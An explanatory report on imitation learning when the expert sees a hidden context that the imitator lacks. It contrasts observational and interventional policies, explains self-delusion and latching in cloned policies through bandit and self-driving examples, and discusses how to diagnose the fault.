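# Interventional and observational policies in imitation learning when the expert sees hidden context

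## An expert who knows something the imitator cannot see

Imitation learning trains a machine to act by copying an expert, usually on the assumption that both see the same things. Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference*, give an example where they do not. Human drivers know the weather forecast, and in icy conditions they slow down even where they see no ice on the road. A self-driving car that learns from recordings of those drivers does not receive the forecast, so its training data contain both slow and fast trips over roads that look the same to its cameras.

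Without a memory, the car mixes the drivers' slow and fast habits at random. Engineers usually add a memory to fix this, but the car can then come to treat its own speed as evidence about the weather. The drivers in the recordings went fast mostly on dry roads, so if the car has been going fast, it infers that the road is probably dry.

### Terms and notation

Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, define imitation learning as acquiring a policy by observing and imitating one or more proficient agents, whom they call the expert. A policy assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. The simplest way to learn one is behaviour cloning, which is ordinary supervised learning. The input is whatever the imitator can see, the label is the action the expert took, and training adjusts the policy to make the recorded actions as probable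 as possible. Much of the method's appeal is that it needs no reward signal and no interaction with the environment.

The standard model of an environment is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. In *Contextual Markov Decision Processes*, Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015) extended this model to cases where the probabilities also depend on a fixed, unseen context. Their motivating example was a website whose visitors behave differently according to age, location or device. A contextual MDP is a family of MDPs with the same states and actions, one for each value of the context. In principle, the context could be included in the state instead, but this would produce several disconnected copies of the problem because the context never changes within an episode.

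Hallak and colleagues had no expert in the picture; their learner worked from rewards. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, and Vuorio and colleagues use the same kind of model for imitation, with an expert who can see the context. The notation is:

- θ, the hidden context: a fact that chance settles at the start of an episode and that stays fixed until the end. The expert sees it and the imitator does not. p(θ) gives the frequency of each value.
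- p(s′ | s, a, θ), the dynamics: the probability of next state s′ after action a in state s. Ice changes how a car responds to its brakes, so θ belongs here.
- π_E(a | s, θ), the expert's policy.
- h_t = (s_1, a_1, …, s_t), the history: everything the imitator has seen and done so far. The imitator's own policy is π(a | h_t).

Because θ is assumed to stay fixed during an episode, the imitator can accumulate evidence about it. If the context changed at every step and left only a momentary trace, remembering past observations would not help it do this. The assumption is a simplification, and Vuorio and colleagues acknowledge that on a long drive the relevant conditions may hold for one section of road and not the next.

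An expert's extra knowledge does not always matter. *RAIL: Representation-Aligned Imitation Learning for Student-Compatible Teacher Policies* (2026) gives a sufficient condition for the student to match the teacher exactly, which is that the teacher's extra information does not help predict the teacher's action once we know what the student sees. For example, a driver who also knows last night's football score meets this condition, but one who has heard the ice warning does not, unless the ice is clearly visible on camera.

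### Without a memory, the imitator averages

Suppose the condition fails and the imitator sees only the current state. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020) proved in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* that cloning then converges to an average of the expert's policies. For any observation, the average is taken over all the situations that produce that observation, weighted by how often each occurs in training.

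Suppose one trip in five is icy, and the expert drives each stretch slowly with probability 0.9 on ice and 0.1 on a dry road. The average is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26, so the cloned car drives slowly on 26% of stretches, whether the road is icy or dry. More data would only make its estimate of this average more precise.

Weihs and colleagues give a starker example, in which a corridor has a goal at one end. The teacher knows which end and walks straight there. The student sees only a few squares around itself, so it steps left or right with equal probability until one of the ends comes into view. It would do better to pick a direction and keep going, turning back if the goal was not there, but it never learns this from the teacher because the teacher never has to search.

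They called the mismatch between the two policies the imitation gap. Swamy and colleagues instead define the gap as the expert's average return (total reward over an episode) minus the imitator's, and this report uses their definition from here on.

### With a memory, its own actions join the evidence

Giving the imitator a memory seems like the obvious fix. If the wheels slip, ice becomes more likely, and a policy that remembers the slip can slow down for the rest of the trip. Bayesian updating calculates the new probabilities. It multiplies each context's prior probability by the probability of the new evidence in that context, then rescales the results so that they sum to one.

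But a history also contains actions, and in the recordings those actions are strong evidence about the ice. Anyone who sees the expert drive one stretch fast should lower the probability of ice from 20% to 2.7%, because the expert rarely drives fast on ice. Behaviour cloning on histories learns to make the same inference, which is correct on the expert's data.

Now the car drives itself. It has no information about the road yet, so it samples a speed from the 26/74 mix and happens to get fast. That sample adds no information, but the cloned policy treats it as the expert's choice and acts as if the probability of ice were 2.7%.

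Suppose the wheels then slip, which at speed happens on half of icy stretches and one in twenty dry ones. An observer who counted only the slip would put the probability of ice at 71%. The cloned policy also counts the choice of speed as evidence, and puts it at 22%. It drives the next stretch slowly with probability 0.27, almost the same as before the trip began, whereas the slip alone would have justified 0.67. The policy wrongly treats each further choice to drive fast as more evidence that the road is dry.

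The error has the name self-delusion. Its visible symptom is latching, in which a policy goes on repeating its early action whatever the feedback.

In causal terms θ is a confounder, an unrecorded variable that influences both the expert's actions and what happens next. Two small graphs show the difference between the recordings and the deployed car, with an arrow from each cause to its effect:

```
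Expert:      action  ←  θ  →  next state
Imitator:    action     θ  →  next state
```

In both graphs, the action and the current state also affect the next state. The expert's graph has an arrow from θ to the action, so seeing the action tells us something about θ. The imitator's graph has no such arrow. The imitator chooses its action based on its history, so the action can depend on θ only through what the history has already revealed. Swamy and colleagues point out that cloning on histories in effect assumes a hybrid of the two graphs, in which the expert took every past action and the imitator takes over at the current step.

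In causal inference, the do-operator, written do(a), marks an action that someone set from outside. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) describes an intervention as replacing the mechanism that normally sets a variable while leaving all the other mechanisms unchanged. On the graph, this deletes the arrows into the action.

In one of their examples, recorded recovery rates make the worse of two treatments look better. Physicians give treatment 0 to the oldest fifth of patients and treatment 1 to everybody else. The youngest 40% of patients would recover under treatment 0, and the youngest 30% would recover under treatment 1, if we take one of the values the example allows. The records therefore show no recoveries on treatment 0 and a 37.5% recovery rate on treatment 1, even though 40% of patients would recover if everyone received treatment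 0, compared with 30% for treatment 1. Age is the confounder, and a learner whose records omit it would draw the wrong conclusion however many records it had.

In the driving example, P(ice | fast) is 2.7%, while P(ice | do(fast)) is 20%. The observational policy, which cloning converges to, conditions on past actions as evidence about the hidden context. The interventional policy treats past actions as interventions, do(a), and updates only on what they caused.

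Some confounders are unknown even to the expert. In *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025) distinguish these from confounders the expert knows, using an example from airline pricing. The people who set the profit margin know the seasonal demand, but the dataset does not include it. Fluctuating operating costs also affect the final price, but the people setting the margin do not know them. Only the seasonal demand resembles a hidden context in the sense used here, and the operating costs call for different methods.

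### Where the idea came from

Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun, then at Cambridge, came to the problem from control theory. In their main paper, *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting* (Ortega and Braun, 2008), they start with a set of controllers, each built for one possible environment, and ask how to combine them without knowing which environment is the real one. A Bayesian mixture updated on everything is best for a passive observer, but they showed that when the controller also acts, the mixture must treat its past actions as interventions. They put the first version online in 2008 and a developed version in 2010, the date many later papers give.

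Their thought experiment is still the clearest argument for this. A statistician observes a data point, updates her model, and draws a simulated second point from it. She would never feed that simulated point back in as data, since it only reflects what was already in her model. Now she learns that the real source will take her simulated point as input and produce a third point that depends on it. The third point is informative, and she needs to know what she sent in order to interpret it, but what she sent is still not evidence. A shorter companion paper, *A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions* (2009), shows the same distinction in a pair of graphs, with the link from the hidden parameter removed once the statistician sets the value herself.

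*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021), a DeepMind report, applies the argument to sequence models, including language models. It summarizes the argument as "one cannot learn from one's own actions, but only from their effects", and illustrates it with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows which is which and always opens the box with the prize. An imitator that picks a box at random and then conditions on having picked it becomes certain that the prize is inside, whichever box it picked. If the imitator instead treats its choice as an intervention, do(a), the probability stays at one half until it opens the box.

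The do-operator gives the right answer only if the causal graph is correct. If someone placed the prize after the choice and based on it, the choice really would determine where the prize is.

Two 2022 papers developed this diagnosis for imitation learning. Swamy and colleagues connected it to the latching that engineers had reported in cloned driving policies since 2006. They also proved that, under certain conditions, training on the imitator's own histories can match the expert's long-run average reward on problems where cloning may never do so. Vuorio and colleagues, who published a journal version of their paper in 2024, looked for a way to learn the interventional policy without querying the expert further.

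*Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (2026) traces the idea to the 2021 report, but that report cites Ortega and Braun's earlier papers for it.

### Three kinds of access

Anyone who knows p(θ), the dynamics and the expert's policy in every context can easily write down the interventional policy. A person training a real system knows none of these and must infer them from data. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis sort imitation methods by whether training involves interaction with the environment or only fixed demonstrations. Hidden context calls for a finer division that separates querying the expert from acting in the environment, because querying the expert is more useful.

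It is best to have an expert who can answer queries. The imitator acts and makes its own mistakes, and the expert, who sees θ, gives the right action at each point. The histories in the training data then contain the imitator's actions and the labels contain the expert's, so the imitator doesn't learn the false link between past actions and θ. DAgger (dataset aggregation), a well-known algorithm from 2011, already works this way, though its inventors designed it for another problem, in which the imitator drifts into states that the expert never visited. However, questioning a human expert thousands of times is expensive, and an expert may not be available at all.

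An imitator that has an environment but no expert to ask can still try actions and see what happens. Its own trials, made without the expert's influence, show how the dynamics vary from one context to another, and the trainer can use that knowledge to reinterpret the old recordings. The environment can be a simulator, or the real world if mistakes there are tolerable.

Learning from recordings alone is the hardest case, even with plenty of data. Ortega and colleagues explain why by considering a point in a recorded episode where the imitator chooses an action the expert did not take. The recording does not show what would have followed that action. Another recording in which the expert did take it does not help, because that episode may have had a different θ.

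They called this an open problem in 2021, and two later papers addressed it. Swamy and colleagues argue that preventing latching requires interaction with the environment. Vuorio and colleagues proved that recordings can suffice in principle, given infinitely many demonstrations of infinite length in which every action recurs infinitely often in every state. The two positions are compatible, since no real set of driving logs comes close to meeting that condition.

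## The observational policy and the interventional policy, computed from the same demonstrations

The two-box prize-or-frog problem, which Ortega and colleagues used to explain self-delusion, is a good first example for the mathematics because every probability in it is zero, one or a half. Let θ be the number of the box with the prize, 1 or 2 with equal probability. The expert always opens box θ, so π_E(a | θ) is 1 when a = θ and 0 otherwise. Recordings of the expert therefore contain only episodes in which box 1 yields a prize and episodes in which box 2 does, in equal numbers.

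Suppose the imitator opens box 1. If it treats that choice as the expert's, Bayes' rule gives

```
P(θ=1 | a=1)  =  (½ × 1) / (½ × 1 + ½ × 0)  =  1
```

If the imitator treats its choice as an intervention, the probability of opening box 1 is some number q that does not depend on where the prize is:

```
P(θ=1 | do(a=1))  =  (½ × q) / (½ × q + ½ × q)  =  ½
```

The q cancels, so the belief stays where it was.

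Half the time the box holds a frog. If we treat the action as an intervention, we can infer from the frog that the prize is in the other box. But if we treat the action as evidence, the probability of each location is undefined, because that calculation gave the frog a probability of zero and Bayes' rule then divides zero by zero. A neural network would still output something, but its training doesn't determine what, because the recordings contain no frogs.

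We also can't tell from the recordings alone which of the two calculations is right. They would look the same if both boxes always held prizes and the expert picked one at random, and then opening either box would guarantee a prize. We get one half only because we know that there is a single prize and that the expert could see it. Vuorio and colleagues make the general point that, without further assumptions, data that omit θ do not determine the interventional policy.

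### Both policies in full

For longer episodes, both policies average the expert's policy over a belief b about the context, and they differ only in the belief.

```
Observational
  π_obs(a | h_t)  =  Σ_θ  b_obs(θ | h_t) · π_E(a | s_t, θ)
  b_obs(θ | h_t)  ∝  p(θ) · Π_k  π_E(a_k | s_k, θ) · p(s_{k+1} | s_k, a_k, θ)

Interventional
  π_int(a | h_t)  =  Σ_θ  b_int(θ | h_t) · π_E(a | s_t, θ)
  b_int(θ | h_t)  ∝  p(θ) · Π_k  p(s_{k+1} | s_k, a_k, θ)
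```

The products run over the earlier steps, k = 1 to t − 1, and ∝ means that we rescale each belief to sum to one over the contexts. If the first state also depends on the context, both beliefs gain a factor p(s_1 | θ).

The observational belief contains one extra factor per step, π_E(a_k | s_k, θ), the probability that the expert would have taken the action in the history. Swamy and colleagues identify this factor as the only difference between the two beliefs, and the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) also attributes the delusion to it. The interventional belief still uses the actions in p(s_{k+1} | s_k, a_k, θ), because how strongly a slip suggests ice depends on how fast the car was going.

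The interventional formula follows from the do-operator in three steps. First, write down the probability that the expert produces a given episode, up to and including the action at time t:

```
p(θ) · p(s_1 | θ) · Π_k [ π_E(a_k | s_k, θ) · p(s_{k+1} | s_k, a_k, θ) ] · π_E(a_t | s_t, θ)
```

Second, apply do(a_1, …, a_{t−1}). This replaces the expert's choice of each earlier action with a fixed value, so every factor π_E(a_k | s_k, θ) inside the product becomes 1. The dynamics stay as they were. The last factor stays too, since nobody has set a_t from outside. Third, sum over θ, and divide by the same sum without the last factor in order to condition on the states. The result is

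```
p(a_t | s_1, …, s_t, do(a_1, …, a_{t−1}))  =  π_int(a_t | h_t)
```

The interventional policy is what the expert would do next if someone who could not see the context had chosen the earlier actions. The observational policy is what the expert would do next if the expert had chosen them. Each is correct under its own assumption about who chose the earlier actions, but an imitator acting alone needs the interventional policy.

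This reading also covers histories in which the expert chose some actions and the imitator chose others. Suppose an instructor who has heard the ice warning drives the first kilometre and then hands over to the car. The instructor's speeds are evidence about the ice, so the belief should include their factors, but it should include none for the speeds the car later chose itself. The rule depends on who chose each action, so applying it requires a record of who was in control.

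Ortega and colleagues extend the formula to a game with a new random hidden parameter in each round, where the expert's choices may depend on everything so far. The algebra is longer, but the likelihoods of the imitator's own actions drop out in the same way.

They also apply the argument to a popular technique in which the user gives a sequence model a desired result, such as a high total reward, and the model predicts the actions that went with that result in the recordings. Choosing the result is an action, and conditioning on it can give the model false information about the context. In the driving example, most trips that arrived early were on dry roads. A car told to arrive early would then act as if the road were dry, although the request has no effect on the ice.

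### One failed pull of an arm

In prize-or-frog, a single observation reveals the hidden context. To compare the two beliefs when evidence is noisy, Ortega and colleagues used a five-armed bandit, a row of five levers in which one, the good arm, is better than the others. The hidden context is the number of the good arm, and all five are equally likely. The expert pulls the good arm with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. A pull succeeds with probability 0.75 on the good arm and 0.25 on any other.

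The imitator starts with a belief of 20% in each arm. It pulls arm 3 at random, and the pull fails. The observational belief multiplies three numbers for each arm (prior, expert's choice, result):

- arm 3: 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.030
- each other arm: 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.015

The total over all five arms is 0.030 + 4 × 0.015 = 0.090, so the belief in arm 3 is 0.030 / 0.090 = 33.3%. It has gone up after a failure. The interventional belief leaves out the middle number:

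- arm 3: 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05
- each other arm: 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15

Now the total is 0.65 and the belief in arm 3 falls to 7.7%.

Each policy's chance of pulling arm 3 again is the expert's policy averaged over its belief about whether arm 3 is good. The expert pulls arm 3 with probability 0.6 if it is good and 0.1 if not. The observational policy repeats the pull with probability 0.333 × 0.6 + 0.667 × 0.1 = 26.7%, and the interventional policy with probability 0.077 × 0.6 + 0.923 × 0.1 = 13.8%. The table also covers the moment before the result and the case where the pull succeeds.

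| After pulling arm 3 | Observational belief in arm 3 | Chance of repeating it | Interventional belief in arm 3 | Chance of repeating it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the result | 60% | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| Failure | 33.3% | 26.7% | 7.7% | 13.8% |
| Success | 81.8% | 50.9% | 42.9% | 31.4% |

The observational belief that an arm is good rises after a failed pull because the expert is six times as likely to pull an arm when it is good as when it is not, while a failure is only three times as likely on a bad arm as on the good one. Each failed pull therefore doubles the odds that this arm is the good one, relative to each other arm.

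The observational numbers follow correctly from the demonstrations. Suppose the expert's first pull is arm 3 in 1,000 recorded episodes, and arm 3 is good in 600 of them and bad in 400. The pull fails in 150 of the 600 and in 300 of the 400, so arm 3 is good in a third of the 450 episodes with a failure. The expert's next pull is arm 3 again in 90 of those 150 episodes and in 30 of the other 300, a total of 120 out of 450, or 26.7%. Behaviour cloning would learn this frequency and predict the expert well.

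Ortega and colleagues printed three runs of 20 rounds for each policy, with arm 1 as the good arm. One observational run settled on arm 1 from the sixth pull. Another pulled arm 3 in 19 of the 20 rounds and had only five successes. The third spent 14 rounds on arm 2. It pulled arm 1 once, in round 10, and returned to arm 2 immediately even though that pull succeeded. The interventional runs switched between arms for longer, but in the final five rounds they chose arm 1 in 14 of 15 pulls.

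The printed runs switch arms less often than the stated probabilities imply. Both policies average the expert's action probabilities, which never exceed 0.6 for any arm, so neither policy can choose an arm with probability above 0.6. The run that got stuck on arm 3 ends with 18 pulls of it in a row, which has a probability of less than 1 in 5,000 under that limit. The runs probably come from a less noisy version of the problem. They still illustrate the contrast between the policies, but reproducing the experiment with the published probabilities should produce more switching.

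### Why histories from a blind policy give the right answer

A trainer who cannot evaluate the formula for the interventional policy can still learn that policy by ordinary supervised learning if the histories come from a policy that has no access to θ.

Call that policy β(a | h). It can be good, bad or random. Among the episodes it produces, Bayes' rule gives the probability of each context after a history h_t:

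```
                    p(θ) · Π_k  β(a_k | h_k) · p(s_{k+1} | s_k, a_k, θ)
P_β(θ | h_t)  =  ───────────────────────────────────────────────────────
                 Σ_θ′  p(θ′) · Π_k  β(a_k | h_k) · p(s_{k+1} | s_k, a_k, θ′)
```

The product of the β terms does not depend on θ, so it cancels from the numerator and denominator, leaving b_int(θ | h_t). If the expert chooses the actions instead of β, the corresponding factor is π_E(a_k | s_k, θ), which varies with the context θ and does not cancel.

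β therefore decides how often each history occurs, but has no effect on what the history implies about the context. This is useful in two ways.

A model trained to infer the context from such histories learns the interventional belief without an explicit do-operator. Vuorio and colleagues rely on this. In their training objective, the log-probability of the exploring policy's actions does not depend on the parameters they are fitting, so they can drop that term.

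The second use needs an expert. At each history, ask the expert, who sees θ, what the next action should be, and train the imitator to predict the answer. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the log-loss (the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer) is lowest when the prediction equals the true frequency of each answer after that history. That frequency is

```
Σ_θ  P_β(θ | h_t) · π_E(a | s_t, θ)  =  π_int(a | h_t)
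```

Counting episodes gives the same result. Suppose a blind imitator pulls arm 3 first in 1,000 episodes. Arm 3 is good in 200 of them, and 50 of those pulls fail. Of the pulls in the other 800 episodes, 600 fail. If the expert is then asked for the next pull after each of the 650 failures, it names arm 3 in 30 of the 50 episodes where arm 3 is good and in 60 of the 600 where it is not. That is 90 out of 650, or 13.8%, the interventional probability from the table. If the imitator strongly preferred arm 3, there would be more of these episodes, but the proportion would be the same.

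Ortega and colleagues prove the result for a learner that generates its own histories during training, a scheme they call counterfactual teaching. The cancellation holds for every version of the learner's policy as it changes. The expert's answer must be used only as a label and never added to the history.

The proof places only weak conditions on β, but real data collection can violate them without anyone noticing. For example, if a safety driver who can see ice takes the wheel whenever the road looks dangerous, some actions in the log depend on θ. The same happens if engineers use a cautious exploration policy in winter and a bold one in summer, because driving style is then correlated with the season, even though neither policy observes θ.

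Each context must also occur as often during data collection as it will in use. The β terms cancel but p(θ) does not, so an imitator trained on histories from a test track that is never icy would act as if roads were never icy. The result covers only histories that β produces. If β never drives fast, for example, the data contain no labels for what to do after driving fast.

Memory length also matters. Suppose β slowed down because of a slip ten minutes ago, and the model in training sees only the last five minutes. The low speed is then real evidence about the ice, because it reflects a slip that β observed but the model's input no longer includes. The β terms depend on events outside that input, so they no longer cancel. This differs from self-delusion because the action did carry information about θ.

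### Posterior sampling and the Bayesian control rule

To act on the interventional policy, the imitator can average the expert's policy over b_int and sample an action from the result, or it can draw one context from b_int and sample an action from the expert's policy for that context. Both methods give every action the same probability. After the failed pull in the bandit, the imitator using the second method draws arm 3 as the good arm with probability 7.7%. It then follows the expert's policy for whichever arm it drew, and pulls arm 3 again in 13.8% of cases overall.

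Drawing a context and acting on it is posterior sampling. It is often easier to program than the sum, because summing over many contexts takes much more computation than drawing one. To match π_int at every step, the imitator has to draw a new context from the updated belief each time.

Ortega and Braun derived the interventional policy without assuming any recordings, while combining controllers for different environments. They looked for the single agent closest to the right controller in relative entropy, the average number of extra bits needed to encode the right controller's behaviour with a code built for the agent. Minimising this quantity gave the observational mixture when they treated past actions as ordinary evidence, and the interventional mixture when they treated them as interventions. They named the interventional solution the Bayesian control rule, and with one controller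 per context it has the same formula as π_int.

Ortega and Braun's companion paper tests the two solutions on a small problem with two possible worlds. In each world, the right controller picks the matching action with probability 0.9, and the environment produces the matching observation with probability 0.6. In 1,000 simulated runs, the observational mixture sometimes converged to the controller for the wrong world, while the control rule always converged to the right one.

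This happens because the two kinds of evidence differ in strength. An observation favours the true world by only about 0.12 bits on average, while an action from a controller favours that controller's own world by about 2.5 bits. Once the observational mixture favours one world, its own actions reinforce that preference about twenty times as strongly as the observations can counter it. The control rule learns only from the observations, so it takes longer to become certain.

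*Partition Tree Weighting for Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits* (Veness, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) compares the control rule with an agent that knows the true environment from the start and follows the right policy for it. The paper bounds the extra bits needed to encode the rule's interactions while it learns. Apart from a fixed number of bits that depends on the prior, each step adds at most the negative logarithm of the current belief in the true environment. In the bandit, that is 2.3 bits at the start, when the belief is 20%, and 0.15 bits once it reaches 90%. If the belief in the true context approaches 100% fast enough, the average number of extra bits per step goes to zero. The bound therefore guarantees little when the results of the agent's actions do not distinguish the contexts.

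Veness and colleagues clarify that the control rule equals Thompson sampling when each policy in the set maximises expected utility in its own environment. An imitator copies its expert even if the expert is not optimal. In the bandit, the expert pulls the good arm only 60% of the time, so an imitator that knows which arm is good still pulls another arm in 40% of rounds. The interventional policy removes the error about the context but keeps the expert's other habits, including bad ones.

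### When an agent should learn from its own actions

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) do not accept that an agent should ignore the evidence in its own choices. The agents in their *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* use this evidence deliberately. Each agent holds beliefs about universes that contain an environment and the agent's own policy. After acting, it raises its belief in the universes where it was likely to take that action, using the same kind of factor that causes the trouble in the observational belief.

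The main example is a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of oneself. If both players cooperate, they get 2 each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. An agent that treats its choice as an intervention holds the copy's move fixed. Defecting then earns one point more whatever the copy does, so both defect and get 1. An agent that treats its choice as evidence expects the copy to make the same choice, so it cooperates and gets 2.

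The argument is serious for systems that meet copies of themselves. Meulemans and colleagues point out that many AI agents share a base model, and that agents facing similar tasks may independently arrive at similar strategies. They add that their choice is also practical, because current foundation models estimate conditional probabilities, and it is not easy to compute the effect of an intervention from those.

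Their results show why this does not justify the cloned policy. They prove that if an embedded agent's prior beliefs about its policy are independent of those about its environment, it behaves exactly like an ordinary agent that updates only on what it observes. A self-driving car meets this condition for ice, because training fixed its policy before the trip, the weather determined θ separately, and the car can learn about θ only through the history. An embedded agent with accurate beliefs about itself would therefore draw no conclusion about the ice from its own speed.

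The cloned policy relies on a model that is wrong about the imitator. Every universe in that model contains an actor who knows the context, because everyone in the recordings did. The convergence theorem of Meulemans and colleagues requires an agent's model to give reasonable weight to the universe the agent is actually in, a condition they call a grain of truth. Prize-or-frog violates this condition because an imitator that picks at random finds a frog half the time, and the cloned model gives that event a probability of zero.

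Whether to condition on an action depends on how the action came about. Conditioning is right for a choice made by someone who saw the context, such as the expert in a recording or the instructor who drives the first kilometre. It is also right for an agent's own earlier choice if that choice reflects observations the agent has since forgotten, as long as the calculation uses the agent's policy and not the expert's. It can also be right when other agents run the same software. If two such cars reach a junction together, each car's decision to wait is good evidence that the other will wait. That decision is still no evidence about ice, so a car could reasonably condition on its action when predicting what the other car will do, and treat the action as an intervention when predicting road conditions.

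Meulemans and colleagues say that the interventional treatment is correct when an agent is truly separate from the environment it models. They also warn that, under their own approach, an embedded agent may believe that departing from its usual behaviour would be a sign that it lives in a bad universe. It then never departs from that behaviour, so it never collects the evidence that would correct the belief. They prove that for any deterministic policy in any deterministic environment, some set of beliefs makes the agent follow exactly that policy.

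## How to tell whether hidden context is breaking a cloned policy

The observational belief contains one factor per step that the interventional belief lacks. In some problems that factor hardly matters, while in others the cloned policy never recovers from its first guess. The outcome depends on whether the context affects what the imitator observes, and on whether the expert's actions reveal more about the context than the environment does. A trainer can often judge both before training. After training, they can expose the fault by testing the policy on its own episodes, but not by measuring its accuracy on the expert's episodes.

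### Does the context leave a trace?

If nothing the imitator observes depends on θ, its belief stays at p(θ) for the whole episode, and no method can infer the context from experience. Swamy and colleagues include such a case in their version of the five-armed bandit. Each pull returns a plus for the good arm and a minus for any other, but the sign flips with a fixed probability. When that probability is one half, every arm is equally likely to return a plus or a minus, so every learner fails.

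Their general condition applies to quantities that depend on the context, such as the reward the expert could still expect after a given action. Some function of the history alone must approach the true value of each quantity as the history grows. The imitator doesn't have to identify θ completely, because it can safely confuse two contexts that call for the same behaviour.

Hidden context can leave an indirect trace in what the policy observes. *Causal confounds in sequential decision making* (Swamy, 2022) describes a car whose sensors miss a stop sign. If all the cars around it slow down for a few moments, it can reasonably infer that it should slow down too.

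At the other extreme, Ortega and colleagues point out that some observations are enough to identify the task immediately. If the camera shows snow on the road, both beliefs are already close to certain and the car's own speed barely changes either, so cloning does little harm.

When θ is available after the fact, as in a simulator or from data such as weather records, a trainer can test whether histories contain a trace of θ by training a classifier to predict it from them. The histories must come from a policy that cannot see θ, because the expert's actions would reveal θ even if the environment did not. If the classifier fails, the result is harder to interpret, because a car that always drives slowly may never skid, and its histories would then contain no sign of ice that faster driving would have exposed.

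### Do the expert's actions reveal more than the environment?

In Ortega and colleagues' bandit problem, a single failed pull of an arm made the cloned policy more confident in that arm. This error is serious only if later pulls don't correct it, so we need to know what happens over many pulls.

Let p be the probability that the expert pulls the good arm, q the probability that it pulls any particular other arm, and r the probability that the good arm succeeds. Other arms succeed with probability 1 − r. Suppose the imitator's belief puts almost all its probability on a wrong arm. The imitator then acts as the expert would if that arm were good, so it pulls the wrong arm with probability p and the truly good arm with probability q. Pulls of the remaining arms do not change its odds between these two arms.

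Pulling the wrong arm adds ln(p/q) to the observational log-odds in its favour, and pulling the good arm subtracts the same amount. The results of either pull count against the wrong arm on average, by (2r − 1)·ln(r/(1 − r)). Weighting each pull by its probability gives the average change per step:

```
Change in the log-odds of the wrong arm against the good arm

Observational:   (p − q)·ln(p/q)  −  (p + q)·(2r − 1)·ln(r/(1 − r))
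Interventional:                   −  (p + q)·(2r − 1)·ln(r/(1 − r))
```

With p = 0.6, q = 0.1 and r = 0.75, the observational change is 0.90 − 0.38, or about +0.51. The odds in favour of the wrong arm typically grow by two thirds with every pull, so the error keeps growing. The interventional change is about −0.38, which cuts those odds by roughly a third per pull until the error disappears.

A cloned policy that has settled on the good arm also stays there, because its actions and their results both support the correct belief. It can therefore settle on any of five arms, depending on early luck, whereas the interventional policy can settle on only one.

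The observational expression is positive exactly when p/q is greater than r/(1 − r). With the numbers above, p/q is 6 and r/(1 − r) is 3. The cloned policy would correct itself only if the good arm succeeded more than six times in seven, or if the expert pulled it less than three times in seven. Data from more consistent demonstrators, which engineers usually prefer, can therefore make this fault worse.

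Vuorio and colleagues examined the same trade-off in the bandit by varying the randomness of both the expert and the environment. They lowered the expert's probability of pulling the good arm from 1 to 1/5 (pure chance), and the good arm's probability of success from 1 to 1/2. The interventional policy performed similarly to the expert in every setting. The cloned policy matched the expert only when the expert was more random than the environment, and did badly when a near-deterministic expert acted in a noisy environment.

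A less obvious danger arises when the context always affects the expert's behaviour but affects the environment only in some places. For example, a driver who knows the road is icy goes slowly for the entire trip, but the road gives evidence of ice only at a sharp bend or a hard stop. Between these events, evidence from the driver's speed keeps accumulating.

### A sharp border between success and failure

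Swamy and colleagues ran their bandit for 2,000 steps, with 100 trials at each combination of expert error and feedback error. Both learners had the full history and used Bayes' rule, one with the action factor and one without, so imperfect neural network training cannot explain why their results differed. The interventional learner matched the expert wherever the feedback carried any information.

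The observational learner matched the expert in some settings and failed in others, with a sharp boundary between the two. In one failure, it picked an arm at random and kept choosing it, so its success rate was still one in five after 2,000 steps.

In the repeated-play calculation, the border is sharp because an average change just below zero eventually removes an error, while one just above zero can make it permanent. If the expert errs 40% of the time, the border falls where one feedback sign in seven is wrong. If the expert errs more often, the border moves to a higher rate of wrong feedback, which agrees with Swamy and colleagues' finding that cloning then tolerates more feedback noise. They warn that this sensitivity makes the failure hard to predict, and outside a bandit problem few trainers know p, q and r well enough to locate the border.

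The experiments on simulated robots are harder to interpret. In HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner had to reach a target speed that changed between episodes. The expert saw the target, but the learner saw only whether it was running too fast or too slowly. In Ant, a four-legged robot had a similar task, but the learner received the target after 200 steps. The cloned policies were trained on 25 demonstrations of up to 1,000 steps each.

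Giving the cloned policies five steps of history lowered their average reward in both tasks. It did no comparable harm to the DAgger learners, and it eventually improved their predictions of the expert's actions. When the target appeared in Ant, every method's errors fell, but the DAgger learners' errors fell the most.

Vuorio and colleagues could not reproduce the HalfCheetah gap. In their own implementation, plain cloning did as well as DAgger. They suspect the original cloned policy was trained on too few demonstrations and drifted into unfamiliar states. The repeated-play calculation also gives reason to doubt that hidden context caused the gap, since the too-fast or too-slow signal was always correct and should have been strong evidence about the target.

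They then made the signal random 20% of the time, and cloning did much worse than an otherwise identical imitator that could see the target. The same happened in a noisy version of Ant and in a spacecraft-landing task where the hidden context determined whether two engine controls were swapped. These runs generated new demonstrations throughout training, so a shortage of data cannot explain the failures. The runs are better evidence that self-delusion occurs outside bandit problems than the original HalfCheetah and Ant results are.

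### Why accuracy on expert data hides the fault

Engineers usually check a cloned policy by measuring how well it predicts expert actions it did not train on. The faulty policy, which is the observational one, scores best on this check because it is by definition the best predictor of an expert's next action from the expert's own history. After one failed pull in the bandit, for example, the interventional policy would score about 0.08 bits worse at predicting the expert's next pull.

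Vuorio and colleagues trained a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, to clone the bandit expert. They tested it separately on the expert's episodes and on episodes where it chose its own actions, and it closely matched the calculated observational policy in both. That policy does much worse than the expert when it chooses its own actions, so the network's poor performance there came from the training objective, not from a failure to learn it.

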